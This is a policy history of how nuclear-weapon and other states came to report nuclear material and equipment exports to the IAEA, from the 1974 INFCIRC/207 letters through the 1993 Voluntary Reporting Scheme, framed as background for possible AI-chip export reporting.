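# Nuclear export reporting from INFCIRC/207 to the Additional Protocol, and whether it could be a model for AI chips

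## What the IAEA could and could not see of nuclear trade

Nuclear export reporting means that governments tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) which nuclear goods leave their territory, in what quantity and for which country. These goods are either nuclear material (uranium, plutonium and thorium in the forms that international inspection covers) or the nuclear industry's specialised equipment and non-nuclear material, such as reactor vessels, centrifuge parts and heavy water. In 1972, states without nuclear weapons began signing agreements with the Agency that required them to report their exports of nuclear material. States with nuclear weapons had no such duty, but in 1974 three of them promised to report voluntarily. In 1993 the Agency opened to all states a voluntary scheme that also covered equipment. Since 1997, states have been able to accept a legal duty to report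 equipment exports by signing up to an agreement called the Additional Protocol.

Whether supplier states could start similar reporting for AI chips, the advanced processors that data centres use to train and run AI models, depends partly on what the nuclear reports added to existing controls. Nuclear trade was already subject to many controls in 1974.

### The Agency and the Treaty

The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna. Its Statute, in force since July 1957, directs it to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not further any military purpose. To that end, it runs safeguards, a system of accounts, reports and inspections used to check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. A Board of Governors of 35 states makes the decisions, and a Secretariat under a Director General does the daily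 work.

The Agency has no general power to look into a country's nuclear affairs. It can ask only for what its agreement with that country provides, and at first these agreements covered little. The first safeguards document, from 1961, covered reactors with less than 100 megawatts of thermal output, the material in them, and small research facilities, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022).

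The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in March 1970, changed the scale of IAEA safeguards. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China, though France and China stayed outside the Treaty until 1992. Every other state is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Those in the Treaty give up nuclear weapons and, under Article III.1, accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

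The nuclear-weapon states have no comparable obligation. Each later opened some civil plants or material to the Agency under a "voluntary offer agreement", partly to ease other states' fears that safeguards would put their own nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

### What a non-nuclear-weapon state has to report

A non-nuclear-weapon state accepts these safeguards by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Nearly all such agreements follow the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, after its number in the Agency's series of information circulars.

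The IAEA tracks nuclear material through bookkeeping. The state keeps a national system of accounts and divides its nuclear industry into "material balance areas", where whatever enters, leaves or stays can be measured. It sends the IAEA an opening inventory, then reports every change, including exports and imports, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened. Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's records and with the material itself.

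The state must also notify the Agency before it exports more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material, normally at least two weeks before anyone prepares the material for shipping. The notice gives the destination, the dates, the expected quantity where possible, and the point at which the receiving state takes over responsibility. Small shipments to the same country within three months are added together, so a state cannot avoid giving notice by splitting a cargo.

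The effective kilogram is a unit that weights material roughly by its usefulness for weapons. For plutonium it is simply the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1% or more the formula is

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × (enrichment)²

with the enrichment as a fraction, and natural uranium counts at one ten-thousandth of its weight. The threshold therefore lies at 1 kilogram of plutonium, about 1.2 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%, 625 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4% (a typical level for power reactors), or 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

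States report less to the IAEA about material at the front end of the fuel cycle, and they need not report ore at all. A state that exports uranium concentrate not yet pure enough to enrich or make into fuel must tell the Agency the quantity, composition and destination, but only if the buyer is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

### Material from the nuclear-weapon states

When nuclear material moves between two states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, the Agency receives a report from each and can compare them, a process called transit matching. If the importer leaves ten drums of uranium off its books, the Agency can detect the omission from the exporter's report.

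The Agency could not check an importer's report against the exporter's when the exporter was a nuclear-weapon state, because such a state had no duty to report transfers in either direction. *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, by Mark Goodman of the US State Department and Warren Stern of Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, describes this as a gap in the Agency's information. The Agency recorded fuel from an American or Soviet plant only if the buyer declared it. This made little difference when the buyer was honest, but the Agency had no second record against which to check a dishonest one. The promise of July 1974, which the Agency published in *Notification to the Agency of Exports and Imports of Nuclear Material* (1974), was to supply that second record.

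### Article III.2 and the Trigger Lists

Article III.2 of the Treaty forbids every party, including nuclear-weapon states, from supplying nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards apply. The same condition covers equipment and other goods "especially designed or prepared" for making, processing or using special fissionable material, which means plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. When a state supplies equipment, the safeguards apply to the nuclear material that passes through it, not to the equipment itself.

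The phrase "especially designed or prepared" limits the rule to items made for nuclear use. The rule covers centrifuge rotor tubes, for example, but not the flow-forming machines that shape them. Those machines are dual-use items because other industries use them too.

But the Treaty does not define the phrase, and exporters had a commercial reason to want a shared interpretation, since a supplier with strict rules could lose orders to one with lax rules. From 1971 to 1974, fifteen supplier states, some of them not yet party to the Treaty, met informally in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger. The group became known as the Zangger Committee. Its two aims were to define the phrase and to set common conditions of supply "on a basis of fair commercial competition" (Zangger Committee, 2026). It decided at the outset that its decisions would not be legally binding.

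On 22 August 1974 ten governments wrote to the Director General that they would follow the Committee's two memoranda. The letters and memoranda appear in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974), or INFCIRC/209. Memorandum A covers nuclear material. Memorandum B contains the first Trigger List, so named because exporting a listed item triggers a requirement for safeguards in the receiving state. Some entries set exact thresholds, such as more than 500 kilograms for zirconium reactor tubes, and more than 30 tonnes to one country in a year for graphite of a stated purity and density. Uranium enrichment, which along with reprocessing was the most sensitive technology on the list, has a one-line entry that covers equipment, other than analytical instruments, "especially designed or prepared for the separation of isotopes of ...".

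Under the memoranda, a government that sells to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the Treaty must tell the buyer's government not to divert the nuclear material to explosives. The seller must also "satisfy itself" that IAEA safeguards will apply. These two conditions do not apply to sales to non-nuclear-weapon states inside the Treaty, which already have to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. But every buyer of Trigger List equipment, inside the Treaty or outside it, must give assurances that the items will not be re-exported to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the Treaty unless that state accepts safeguards.

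The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to an explosion in 1974, when India, a non-nuclear-weapon state, set off a nuclear device. The explosion showed that a buyer could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven governments, including France, which had not yet joined the Treaty, began meeting in London in 1975. In January 1978 the IAEA received the guidelines that they and later participants had agreed on, which included a Trigger List slightly broader than the Zangger Committee's.

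According to the group's current account of itself, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), a supplier should authorise a transfer only if the receiving government gives formal assurances. The receiving government must also promise not to pass on the most sensitive goods, such as heavy water and enrichment equipment, without the supplier's consent. These rules are also not legally binding in themselves, and each government applies them through its own law. In 1992 the group added a separate list for dual-use items.

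The importing government gives all these assurances to the exporting government. Goodman and Stern observe that the Zangger Committee's rules contain no requirement to communicate with the IAEA. The Agency belongs to neither group. It knew the rules of the trade because it circulated the groups' letters to its own members, but the letters contained no information about individual sales.

### Equipment that nobody reported

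The Agency did not learn of equipment sales from the importer either, because INFCIRC/153 covers only nuclear material. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, explain why reports of these sales seemed unnecessary. The negotiators of 1970 and 1971 regarded obtaining nuclear material as the main obstacle to making a weapon. Exporters could also presume that a non-nuclear-weapon state in the Treaty would use the equipment only in safeguarded activities, since it had accepted safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities.

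That argument is circular because it assumes the importer's good faith, which safeguards exist to check.

The omission mattered most for enrichment. A centrifuge programme can advance a long way before it uses uranium, because engineers first have to make rotors and test them mechanically. Until 1992, the standard rule also let a state wait until 180 days before bringing nuclear material into a new plant to submit the design. A government could therefore import the parts and build most or even all of an enrichment plant without telling the Agency, and still keep to the letter of its agreement. Rosenthal and colleagues record that Iraq, a Treaty member with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, made extensive use of imported, specially designed items in its undeclared conversion and centrifuge work. Inspectors did not find the programme until 1991.

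### Licence, consent, notice and report

A single shipment can involve an export licence, a supplier's right of consent, an advance notice and a report after the fact, and people often confuse them. Suppose a fuel plant in the United States sells a Japanese electric utility 20 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4%, which is 32 effective kilograms. Suppose also that the uranium came from Australia, on terms that give Australia a say in where it goes.

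The plant needs an export licence from its own government, in this case the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), before the cargo may leave. The IAEA has no part in the decision, and neither does the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which takes no collective decisions on licence applications.

A valid American licence does not remove Australia's right of consent. When a supplier state attaches conditions to nuclear material, those "obligations" stay with the material after the first sale. According to the NRC's *Export and Import of Nuclear Equipment and Materials* (2000), the US government must obtain consent before it releases such material to a third party. Japan may in turn need American consent before it sends the fuel anywhere else. The 2000 rule also required companies to report all the obligations on their material, where before they had reported only its country of origin.

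Advance notice is for information and does not require approval. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Circumstances requiring advance notification* requires the plant to notify the NRC of any licensed shipment above one effective kilogram to a non-nuclear-weapon state. Its *Timing of advance notification* sets the deadline at 20 days before the plant prepares the material for shipment. The US government then informs the IAEA at least ten days before export. If the exporter were a non-nuclear-weapon state, the IAEA could use that time to identify and measure the material or seal it, but INFCIRC/153 forbids the IAEA to delay the transfer.

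The last step is the inventory change report, which the Japanese government must send the Agency by 30 April if the fuel arrives in Japan on 10 March. That is too late to stop anything, but the Agency can use the report as evidence by comparing it with what the Americans announced.

If the same ship had carried a reactor pressure vessel in 1980, the seller would still have needed a licence, and Japan would still have given Washington its assurances under the suppliers' guidelines. But neither government would have had to tell the IAEA about the sale, before or afterwards.

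Three reporting arrangements have dealt with these gaps, the first for nuclear material only and the later two for equipment as well.

| Year | Arrangement | Who reports | What they report | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | INFCIRC/207 reporting | United States, United Kingdom and Soviet Union (now Russia); France from 1984, China from 1991 | Exports of more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states; imports above that amount of material under safeguards in the exporting state | No; the five states later wrote the promise, to varying degrees, into their voluntary offer agreements |
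| 1993 | Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Any state that joins by an exchange of letters with the IAEA | Nuclear material that safeguards agreements leave unreported; exports and imports of specified equipment and non-nuclear material | No |
| 1997 | Additional Protocol | Each state with a protocol in force (nuclear-weapon states choose which measures to accept) | Exports of the equipment and non-nuclear material in Annex II, every quarter; imports when the IAEA asks | Yes |

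## The 1974 promise by three nuclear-weapon states: INFCIRC/207

INFCIRC/207 reporting began on 10 July 1974, when the Soviet, British and American representatives to the IAEA each wrote to the Director General that their government would from then on tell the Agency about its exports and imports of nuclear material. In the IAEA's summary, they did so "in the interest of assisting the Agency in its safeguards activities". The letters arrived on 11 July. The Agency published them on 26 July, according to its index of *Information Circulars*.

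Each letter was a unilateral undertaking in which a government announced what it would do. The Agency only had to receive the information and circulate the letter to its members. The arrangement required no treaty and no vote by the Board of Governors, and it set no penalty for a government that reported late or stopped reporting.

Using letters was quick, with sixteen days between signature and publication. The American safeguards agreement, which covers the same transfers in one of its articles, went to the Board in September 1976 but did not enter into force until December 1980. The agreement's dates come from the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, a State Department edition of the text with a short history.

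### What the governments promised to report

The terms are easiest to follow in China's letter joining the arrangement on 15 November 1991, which the IAEA published in full. One part covers exports and the other covers imports.

China reports any export of more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes. It normally notifies the Agency at least ten days before the export, identifying the material, the company that will prepare it, and the state and company that will receive it. It gives the expected composition and quantity if it can. If a second country will process the material and pass it on to a third, China also names the final destination. Promptly after shipment, it confirms the date and the actual quantity and composition.

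China reports imported nuclear material if it exceeds one effective kilogram and was under IAEA safeguards in the exporting state immediately before it left. As soon as possible after receipt, China names the sender and gives the material's description, composition and quantity. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs has since described the promise as covering imports from non-nuclear-weapon states. The two descriptions usually apply to the same imports, but the letter's wording also covers material from a safeguarded plant in another nuclear-weapon state.

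The promise does not cover equipment, exports for military purposes, or source material (natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium) meant for non-nuclear use. China also did not invite inspectors to check what it reported.

France had made its promise in a letter dated 7 February 1984, which appears in the IAEA's *Notification à l'Agence d'exportations et d'importations de matières nucléaires* (1984). The letter matches the Chinese one point by point, including the ten days and the clause on final destinations. Both governments were still outside the Treaty when they made the promise.

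Goodman and Stern call the French and Chinese commitments similar to those of 1974. In their summary, however, the 1974 promise covers only exports of material that would have to come under safeguards in the receiving state. In their later letters, France and China promised to report peaceful exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state, whether or not safeguards would apply there. The American rule on advance notice, in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to shipments that go "directly or indirectly" to a non-nuclear-weapon state.

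### The threshold

The French and Chinese letters use the effective kilogram without defining it. The definition is in the safeguards agreements, such as the Soviet one in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* (1985). Besides the rules already given, the definition counts thorium, and depleted uranium with an enrichment of 0.5% or below, at 0.00005 of their weight. An exporter can therefore ship up to 20 tonnes of depleted uranium or thorium without a report.

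Squaring the enrichment allows more uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, to go unreported when it is dilute. If *e* is the enrichment as a fraction, a shipment exactly at the threshold weighs 1/*e*² kilograms and contains 1/*e* kilograms of uranium-235. That is 25 kilograms at 4% enrichment, 5 kilograms at 20% and 1.1 kilograms at 90%. The threshold is looser for dilute uranium because the buyer would have to enrich it further to use it in a weapon.

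The threshold applies to each shipment separately. The French and Chinese letters lack the rule that makes non-nuclear-weapon states add small exports together. An exporter could send nine shipments of 0.9 kilograms of plutonium, 8.1 kilograms in all, without having to report any of them. An importer with a comprehensive safeguards agreement would still have to enter all nine in its accounts.

### Transit matching, step by step

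To see how transit matching worked, suppose that in 1976 a British plant sells ten cylinders of enriched uranium to a fuel factory in Sweden, a non-nuclear-weapon state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Each cylinder holds about 1,500 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4%. The cargo comes to 15,000 × 0.04², or 24 effective kilograms, far above the threshold.

The ship leaves on 20 March and arrives on 25 March. The Agency then collects these records, with two possible versions of the last one:

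| Record | Reporting state | Uranium | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice, by 10 March | United Kingdom | about 15,000 kg | about 600 kg |
| Confirmation, soon after 20 March | United Kingdom | 14,985 kg | 599.4 kg |
| Inventory change report, by 30 April, if all ten cylinders are on the books | Sweden | 14,976 kg | 599.0 kg |
| The same report, if only nine are on the books | Sweden | 13,486 kg | 539.4 kg |

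The Agency matches the British confirmation to the Swedish report by the dates, the companies and the description of the material, then subtracts one quantity from the other.

If Sweden reports ten cylinders, the two figures differ by 9 kilograms, or 0.06%. Safeguards accountants call this a shipper/receiver difference, the gap between what the shipper stated for a batch and what the receiver measured. Two plants with different scales and laboratories will rarely get identical results. The Agency has to judge whether the gap is within measurement error, and whether gaps between the same two plants are consistently in the same direction, since small losses can add up.

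If Sweden reports nine cylinders, 1,499 kilograms are missing, including about 60 kilograms of uranium-235. The Agency would then ask both governments whether the tenth cylinder left Britain, whether it is still in a port, and whether the factory recorded it under a different batch or in the following month's report. Most such mismatches would presumably have an ordinary explanation like these. If none fits, the cylinder may have reached Sweden and been deliberately left out of the records.

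The Agency could press Sweden much harder than it could press Britain. Sweden's safeguards agreement requires it to clarify its reports on request and allows inspectors to go to the factory, count the cylinders and measure their contents. If routine inspections and Sweden's explanations are not enough, the Agency can seek a special inspection. Britain in 1976 had only made a promise, so it could leave the Agency's letter unanswered.

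The voluntary report worked because the receiver already had a binding duty to account for the material. Goodman and Stern describe transit matching as a check on both the completeness of the non-nuclear-weapon states' declarations and the consistency of the two reports. If Sweden had also been reporting voluntarily, with no such duty, an unmatched British report would have shown only that one of the two governments had not reported.

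Sweden's reporting duty also provided some check on Britain. If Sweden reported a delivery from Britain and the Agency had no British report of it, the Agency would know that Britain had not kept its promise in at least that case. This check fails if neither government reports the delivery.

Import reports guard against a different trick, in which a government hides plutonium by recording a false export. Suppose that a non-nuclear-weapon state's accounts show that it sent Britain used reactor fuel containing 40 kilograms of plutonium for reprocessing. Inspectors would stop looking for that plutonium in the state, whether or not the fuel had left. A British report that the fuel had arrived, with its quantity and composition, would let the Agency tell a real export from an invented one.

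### Transfers at the edge of the promise

A sale from one nuclear-weapon state to another mostly falls outside the arrangement. On the French and Chinese terms, the exporter reports nothing, because those terms cover only exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. The importer reports the material only if it was under IAEA safeguards before export, and in nuclear-weapon states the Agency safeguards only the few plants it has chosen. A fuller report would have been of little use for transit matching, because neither government has to account to the Agency for all its civil material, so the Agency has no complete inventory to compare with the shipment.

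The promise is less clear about material that passes through a second nuclear-weapon state on its way to a buyer elsewhere. Suppose China sends natural uranium to Russia for enrichment, and Russia sends the enriched uranium on to South Korea. The clause on final destinations suggests China should name South Korea in its report. But China promised to report exports *to* non-nuclear-weapon states, and a Chinese official could argue that this one went to Russia. The American rule avoids this ambiguity by including the words "directly or indirectly".

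The exemption for non-nuclear use depends on what the exporter believes about the buyer's purpose. Industry uses depleted uranium for its weight, and the safeguards agreements list alloys and ceramics among the non-nuclear uses of nuclear material. A French company's export of 30 tonnes of depleted uranium, or 1.5 effective kilograms, needs no report if the buyer wants it for ballast, but does if the buyer wants it for a reactor. The exemption covers only source material, so enriched uranium and plutonium remain reportable whatever their intended use.

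Later agreements narrowed this exemption for some exporters. The *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* applies to the non-nuclear-weapon states in Euratom, the European Union's nuclear community. It requires governments to report exports from the community of early-stage source material for specifically non-nuclear purposes once they exceed 10 tonnes of uranium. The UK government's (2018) protocol with the Agency sets the same threshold for source material that is not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment and is exported to non-nuclear-weapon states.

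### How far the promise became binding

Goodman and Stern write that all five nuclear-weapon states later made these reports legally binding through their voluntary offer agreements. But two of the agreements entered into force before the state had written its letter, and at least two make reporting binding for only part of the state's trade.

| State | Letter | Agreement in force | What the agreement makes binding |
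|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | July 1974 | August 1978 | The reports, according to Goodman and Stern |
| United States | July 1974 | December 1980 | Information on exports and imports for the whole country |
| France | February 1984 | September 1981 | The reports, according to Goodman and Stern |
| Soviet Union | July 1974 | June 1985 | The terms of the 1974 letter, for selected facilities only |
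| China | November 1991 | September 1989 | The same terms as its later letter, for selected facilities only |

The British agreement was the earliest. According to the European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979), it carried out Britain's voluntary offer and entered into force on 14 August 1978.

Article 89 of the IAEA's agreement with the Soviet Union cites the 1974 letter by date and makes the reporting it promised a duty. Neither side can change the scope of the information without the other's consent. But the duty applies only to transfers to or from a facility that the Agency has selected for safeguards. The Soviet offer consisted of several nuclear power stations and research reactors, which use fuel but do not manufacture it for foreign customers. The plants that did were not part of the offer, so the Agency still had only the letter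 to cover their exports.

The American article is much wider than the Soviet one because it covers nuclear material exported from and imported into the United States and does not mention selected facilities. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation records that in early 1981 the Agency first selected two power reactors and one fuel fabrication plant for full safeguards, out of more than 200 eligible facilities. Under the Soviet wording, the American duty would have begun with those three sites. The American article is looser on content, however. It requires reports under "arrangements made with the Agency as, for example, those set forth in INFCIRC/207", which fixes the duty to report but leaves the details to the arrangements.

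China took the steps in the opposite order. Its agreement sets out the export and import terms in full and applies them to selected facilities. According to an IAEA fact sheet, the agreement entered into force on 18 September 1989, more than two years before China's 1991 letter. In the letter, China promised to do for the whole country what the agreement already required for those few facilities.

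Where reporting is binding, the state must also send a special report if material may have gone missing in transit or a shipment is seriously late. This requirement applies only to transfers involving selected facilities, even in the American agreement. The Agency may not publish what it learns under the agreements or pass it to other governments, so outsiders cannot check whether a particular shipment was reported.

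The remedies for a missing report also differ. If the Board finds the United States in non-compliance with any part of its agreement, it can call for a remedy and, if none follows, report the matter under the Agency's Statute, which provides for reports to the UN Security Council. The corresponding Soviet article applies only when the Agency cannot verify that material has stayed in the selected facilities, so a late or missing export report is not enough by itself. Both agreements also allow either side to leave on six months' notice after consultations. The American agreement allows this only if the two sides cannot agree on changes, and the Soviet one only if the side leaving considers that the agreement no longer serves its purpose.

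## The 1993 Voluntary Reporting Scheme and the binding system it replaced

In February 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors endorsed the Voluntary Reporting Scheme, which opened reporting to every state and covered equipment for the first time. The Secretariat had proposed a much broader system in January 1992. States would also have reported what they produced and held, inspectors would have checked the reports, and a new legal agreement would eventually have made reporting compulsory. Governments objected to most of this plan over the following year, and the scheme was what they could still agree on.

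### What inspectors found in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN Security Council resolution gave the IAEA far wider powers in Iraq than any safeguards agreement provides. IAEA inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret programme to enrich uranium and develop nuclear weapons for years while under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Part of the work took place at the Al Tuwaitha research centre, where Iraq had declared three facilities to the IAEA and used other buildings for undeclared work.

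Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Additional Protocol*, a history based on the Board's records, gives examples of the foreign goods the programme relied on. Iraq had bought designs and equipment for uranium conversion plants at Al Jesira, high-voltage power supplies for separating uranium isotopes electromagnetically, and centrifuge assemblies and components. The exporting states had not told the Agency about these sales. If they had, the Agency could have asked Iraq which safeguarded plant the goods were for. Goodman and Stern add that Iraq also imported dual-use items.

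In the year before the war, some governments were already tracking and intercepting purchases for Iraq's centrifuge programme, but they did not pass their evidence to the IAEA. The *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Additional Protocol* suggests they may have held it back because it did not show where in Iraq the goods had gone, so the Agency could not have used it to choose a site to inspect. Export reports could likewise have shown that Iraq was buying centrifuge parts, but probably not where it was assembling them.

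Iraq's uranium exposed a different gap, in the reporting of domestic production. Iraq declared the ore concentrate, which mills extract from uranium ore, that it imported from Niger and Portugal, and did not misuse it. But it also made more than 100 tons of concentrate at Al Qaim and fed it into the conversion plant at Al Jesira. Because the concentrate was not yet pure enough for full safeguards, Iraq did not have to report how much it made or where. Reports from exporters would not have revealed this production, since no other country had supplied the material.

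The Secretariat therefore had grounds to ask for two kinds of report. Suppliers could report equipment sales, giving the Agency evidence from outside the country it was monitoring. Every state could also report its own production, but the Agency would have to trust those reports unless inspectors could check them.

Hans Blix, the Director General, drew the lesson that "Inspectors must have information about where they should look." The American delegate quoted him at the September 1992 General Conference, the yearly meeting of the Agency's members, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1993). In Iraq the information had come from defectors and satellites, but Blix wanted exporters, the media and member states to supply it in future.

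### The plan of January 1992

The Secretariat set out its plan in GOV/2568, a paper for the Board with one part on nuclear material and one on equipment. Under the part on material, states would report all exports of nuclear material to countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements, above a small exempt quantity. Those countries would report all their exports and imports, including ore concentrate and material for non-nuclear uses. They would also report how much ore concentrate they produced and held at each location, and inspectors could check these early-stage materials.

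The second part would have created a similar system for equipment and non-nuclear material on a list that the Agency would establish. Suppose a German company sells 500 centrifuge rotor tubes to a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Germany would report the export and the buying state would report the import. The Agency would compare the two reports, then check whether the buying state had declared an enrichment plant that could use the tubes. Inspectors would visit the plant to confirm that the operator had received and installed the tubes, and would confirm on later visits that they were still in use there. The buying state would also report any listed items that it already held or made itself, with their locations, and inspectors could check those too.

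The Board could not impose all this by a vote, because any measure that goes beyond a safeguards agreement needs the consent of the states concerned, as the IAEA later emphasised in *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1994). The Secretariat therefore proposed that states begin by reporting voluntarily, and asked the Board to request a protocol, an additional legal agreement that would provide the authority to require reporting. Goodman and Stern describe the plan simply as mandatory. That fits its final aim, but reporting could not have become mandatory before there was a protocol.

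Another reform passed more easily at the same Board meeting because it needed no new duty. States with comprehensive safeguards agreements already had to give the Agency design information about new plants, and the only dispute was how early. In February 1992 the Board endorsed the recommendation that they provide it before construction began, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992). This required changes to the technical arrangements attached to each agreement. The agreements did not require states to report equipment sales, so the Board had no existing duty for those sales to bring forward or tighten.

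### The objections of February 1992

Blix made concessions before the formal debate began. After an informal presentation to Board members on 5 February, he wrote to the Chairman asking that all states report, including the nuclear-weapon states, and that the Board postpone any decision on verification until it had settled the reporting system.

Nine non-nuclear-weapon states spoke in favour of the first request, for wider reporting: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Egypt, Germany, Hungary, Japan and Norway. The United Kingdom and the United States also accepted it.

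Canada was concerned about the cost and effectiveness of verification and welcomed Blix's decision to "abandon" it, although he had asked only to postpone it. Russia, the United States and China doubted that checks would achieve much beyond extra expense. Britain was also sceptical, though it did not rule out spot checks on nuclear material. France supported checks on equipment, but only within routine inspections, so that they would be "neither exhaustive nor systematic".

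Money was a constraint because the Agency was working under a policy of no real budget growth, as *End User Needs for Enhanced IAEA Safeguards Information Management Capabilities* (Badalamente, Anzelon et al., 1994) explains. Its safeguards department had about 200 trained inspectors and a yearly budget of about $65 million, plus roughly a third of that amount from other contributions. If those inspectors had followed every listed pump and rotor tube to its place of use, they would have had less time for plutonium and enriched uranium. Switzerland suggested relying more on national accounting systems and regional ones such as Euratom's. Blix answered complaints about cost by asking what price governments would pay for confidence that the risk of proliferation was extremely small.

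Other objections concerned national law. Japan opposed the equipment part of the plan because it went beyond INFCIRC/153 and would require significant changes to domestic laws and regulations. Nigeria, speaking for the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, resisted measures that might conflict with national law and asked for more detail on what states would have to provide. Even the European Community, which had volunteered to report, had to amend a Euratom regulation in July 1993 before it could fully deliver its reports.

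India said it would be hard to collect the information from commercial and industrial manufacturers. This was a stronger argument against production reports than against export reports, at least in the supplier states. A company there already had to apply for a licence to export a listed item, so its government had a record of the sale. Governments did not necessarily have a similar record of goods made and used at home. Canada and the United States opposed production reports for equipment, and Canada was reluctant to accept them for nuclear material too.

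France was more willing, and reminded the Board that events in Iraq might have been avoided if the Agency had received reports on transfers, production and inventories of ore concentrate. This assumes that Iraq would have told the truth about Al Qaim, which seems unlikely. But a binding duty would at least have forced Iraq to disclose its production or break an agreement, whereas in the 1980s it could lawfully say nothing.

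States also disagreed about the equipment list. The United States supported reporting equipment transfers and suggested using the list of the Zangger Committee or the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Mexico replied that this would be "tantamount to endorsing the guidelines of a small group of countries" without regard for the interests of importers. China considered it premature to decide on equipment reports before the Board had clarified which items they would cover.

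Belgium raised dual-use items, although nobody had proposed including them, and warned that the Agency would need highly qualified staff to draw up and maintain such a long and technical list. The *Review* identifies this as the first mention of dual-use equipment at a Board meeting on strengthening safeguards. None of the later drafts included these items, so even complete reports would have omitted part of what Iraq had bought.

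### From universal reporting to exports alone

On 18 May 1992 the Secretariat replaced its plan with two papers, GOV/2588 on nuclear material and GOV/2589 on equipment. Both proposed "universal reporting" by all states. Neither called for production reports or routine inspections. Inspectors would make checks only to clarify an inconsistency that other means of analysis had revealed, and only in a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

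GOV/2588 went further than the January plan in one respect. It asked nuclear-weapon states and states with older, more limited safeguards agreements, such as India and Pakistan, to report their inventories of nuclear material in peaceful use. The Agency would have learned from these reports about material that those states had no duty to place under safeguards.

The Board discussed the papers in June. Many members supported a universal system, but some had reservations about import reports and others questioned the list and the practical arrangements. According to Goodman and Stern, the Board was not prepared to endorse a universal reporting obligation. It told the Secretariat to revise the papers and agreed that willing states could report voluntarily in the meantime. In July, Blix invited states to take part, and the Secretariat circulated forms.

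Canada explained its doubts about this arrangement at the General Conference in September. It wanted an "early warning system" based on export reports, but thought one would work only if all states took part, with or without nuclear weapons. According to Canada's statement in the IAEA's *Record of the Eighty-Seventh Meeting* (1992), inviting governments to report whatever they considered appropriate might attract too few states and incomplete reports. Canada would consider providing some information that its existing practice allowed, but before changing its regulations it wanted a system that encouraged every member to participate. It also advised the Secretariat not to spend much on analysing reports until it was receiving a substantial number.

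Canada then argued that import reports were unnecessary because the Agency could compare an export with the buyer's declared nuclear programme and ask questions if the two did not fit. If importers reported as well, the Secretariat would have to match every pair of reports.

This argument is persuasive when the exporter reports reliably. In the example of the rotor tubes, the German report alone would show that a country with no declared enrichment plant was buying centrifuge parts. But the Agency could no longer find gaps in exporters' reports by checking them against honest importers' declarations, as Swedish records could reveal a missing British report under the 1974 arrangement. A dishonest importer could also hide a purchase without having to make a false declaration.

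China considered the range of nuclear material too broad. It thought reports on ore concentrate, natural and depleted uranium, and thorium meant for non-nuclear activities would add to the Agency's workload without improving safeguards. Most such material probably did go into ordinary industrial products, but Iraq had shown that ore concentrate could be used in a secret programme. South Korea continued to support the plan and hoped for a "non-discriminatory and truly universal" regime.

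On 30 November 1992, while the Secretariat was revising its papers, the twelve members of the European Community made their own offer in matching notes, which appear in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Member States of the European Community* (1992). For equipment, they promised to report only exports of items on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Trigger List. They asked the Agency to confirm that it would keep the information confidential, would not treat it as supplied under their safeguards agreements, and would not routinely verify it.

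The Secretariat submitted its final proposal, GOV/2629, on 22 January 1993. The paper explained the value of a wide range of information, including production and imports of equipment, but recommended a scheme based on the few categories for which the Secretariat saw an "emerging consensus". States would report both imports and exports of nuclear material, but only exports of listed equipment and non-nuclear material. The Board's Chairman called the proposal a radical revision of the earlier papers. Its provisions for equipment closely resembled Canada's September proposal and the Community's November offer.

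| | GOV/2568, January 1992 | GOV/2588 and GOV/2589, May 1992 | GOV/2629, January 1993, as the Board endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | States with comprehensive safeguards agreements; other states on their trade with them | All states | Any state that chooses to |
| Exports and imports of nuclear material | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Production of nuclear material | Ore concentrate, by location | Dropped | Optional extra |
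| Inventories of nuclear material | Early-stage material, by location | Kept and extended to states without comprehensive safeguards agreements | Dropped |
| Exports of equipment | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Imports of equipment | Kept | Kept | Optional extra |
| Production and inventories of equipment | By location | Dropped | Dropped |
| Verification | Routine checks on arrival, installation and use | Only to clarify inconsistencies, in states with comprehensive safeguards agreements | No new right of access |
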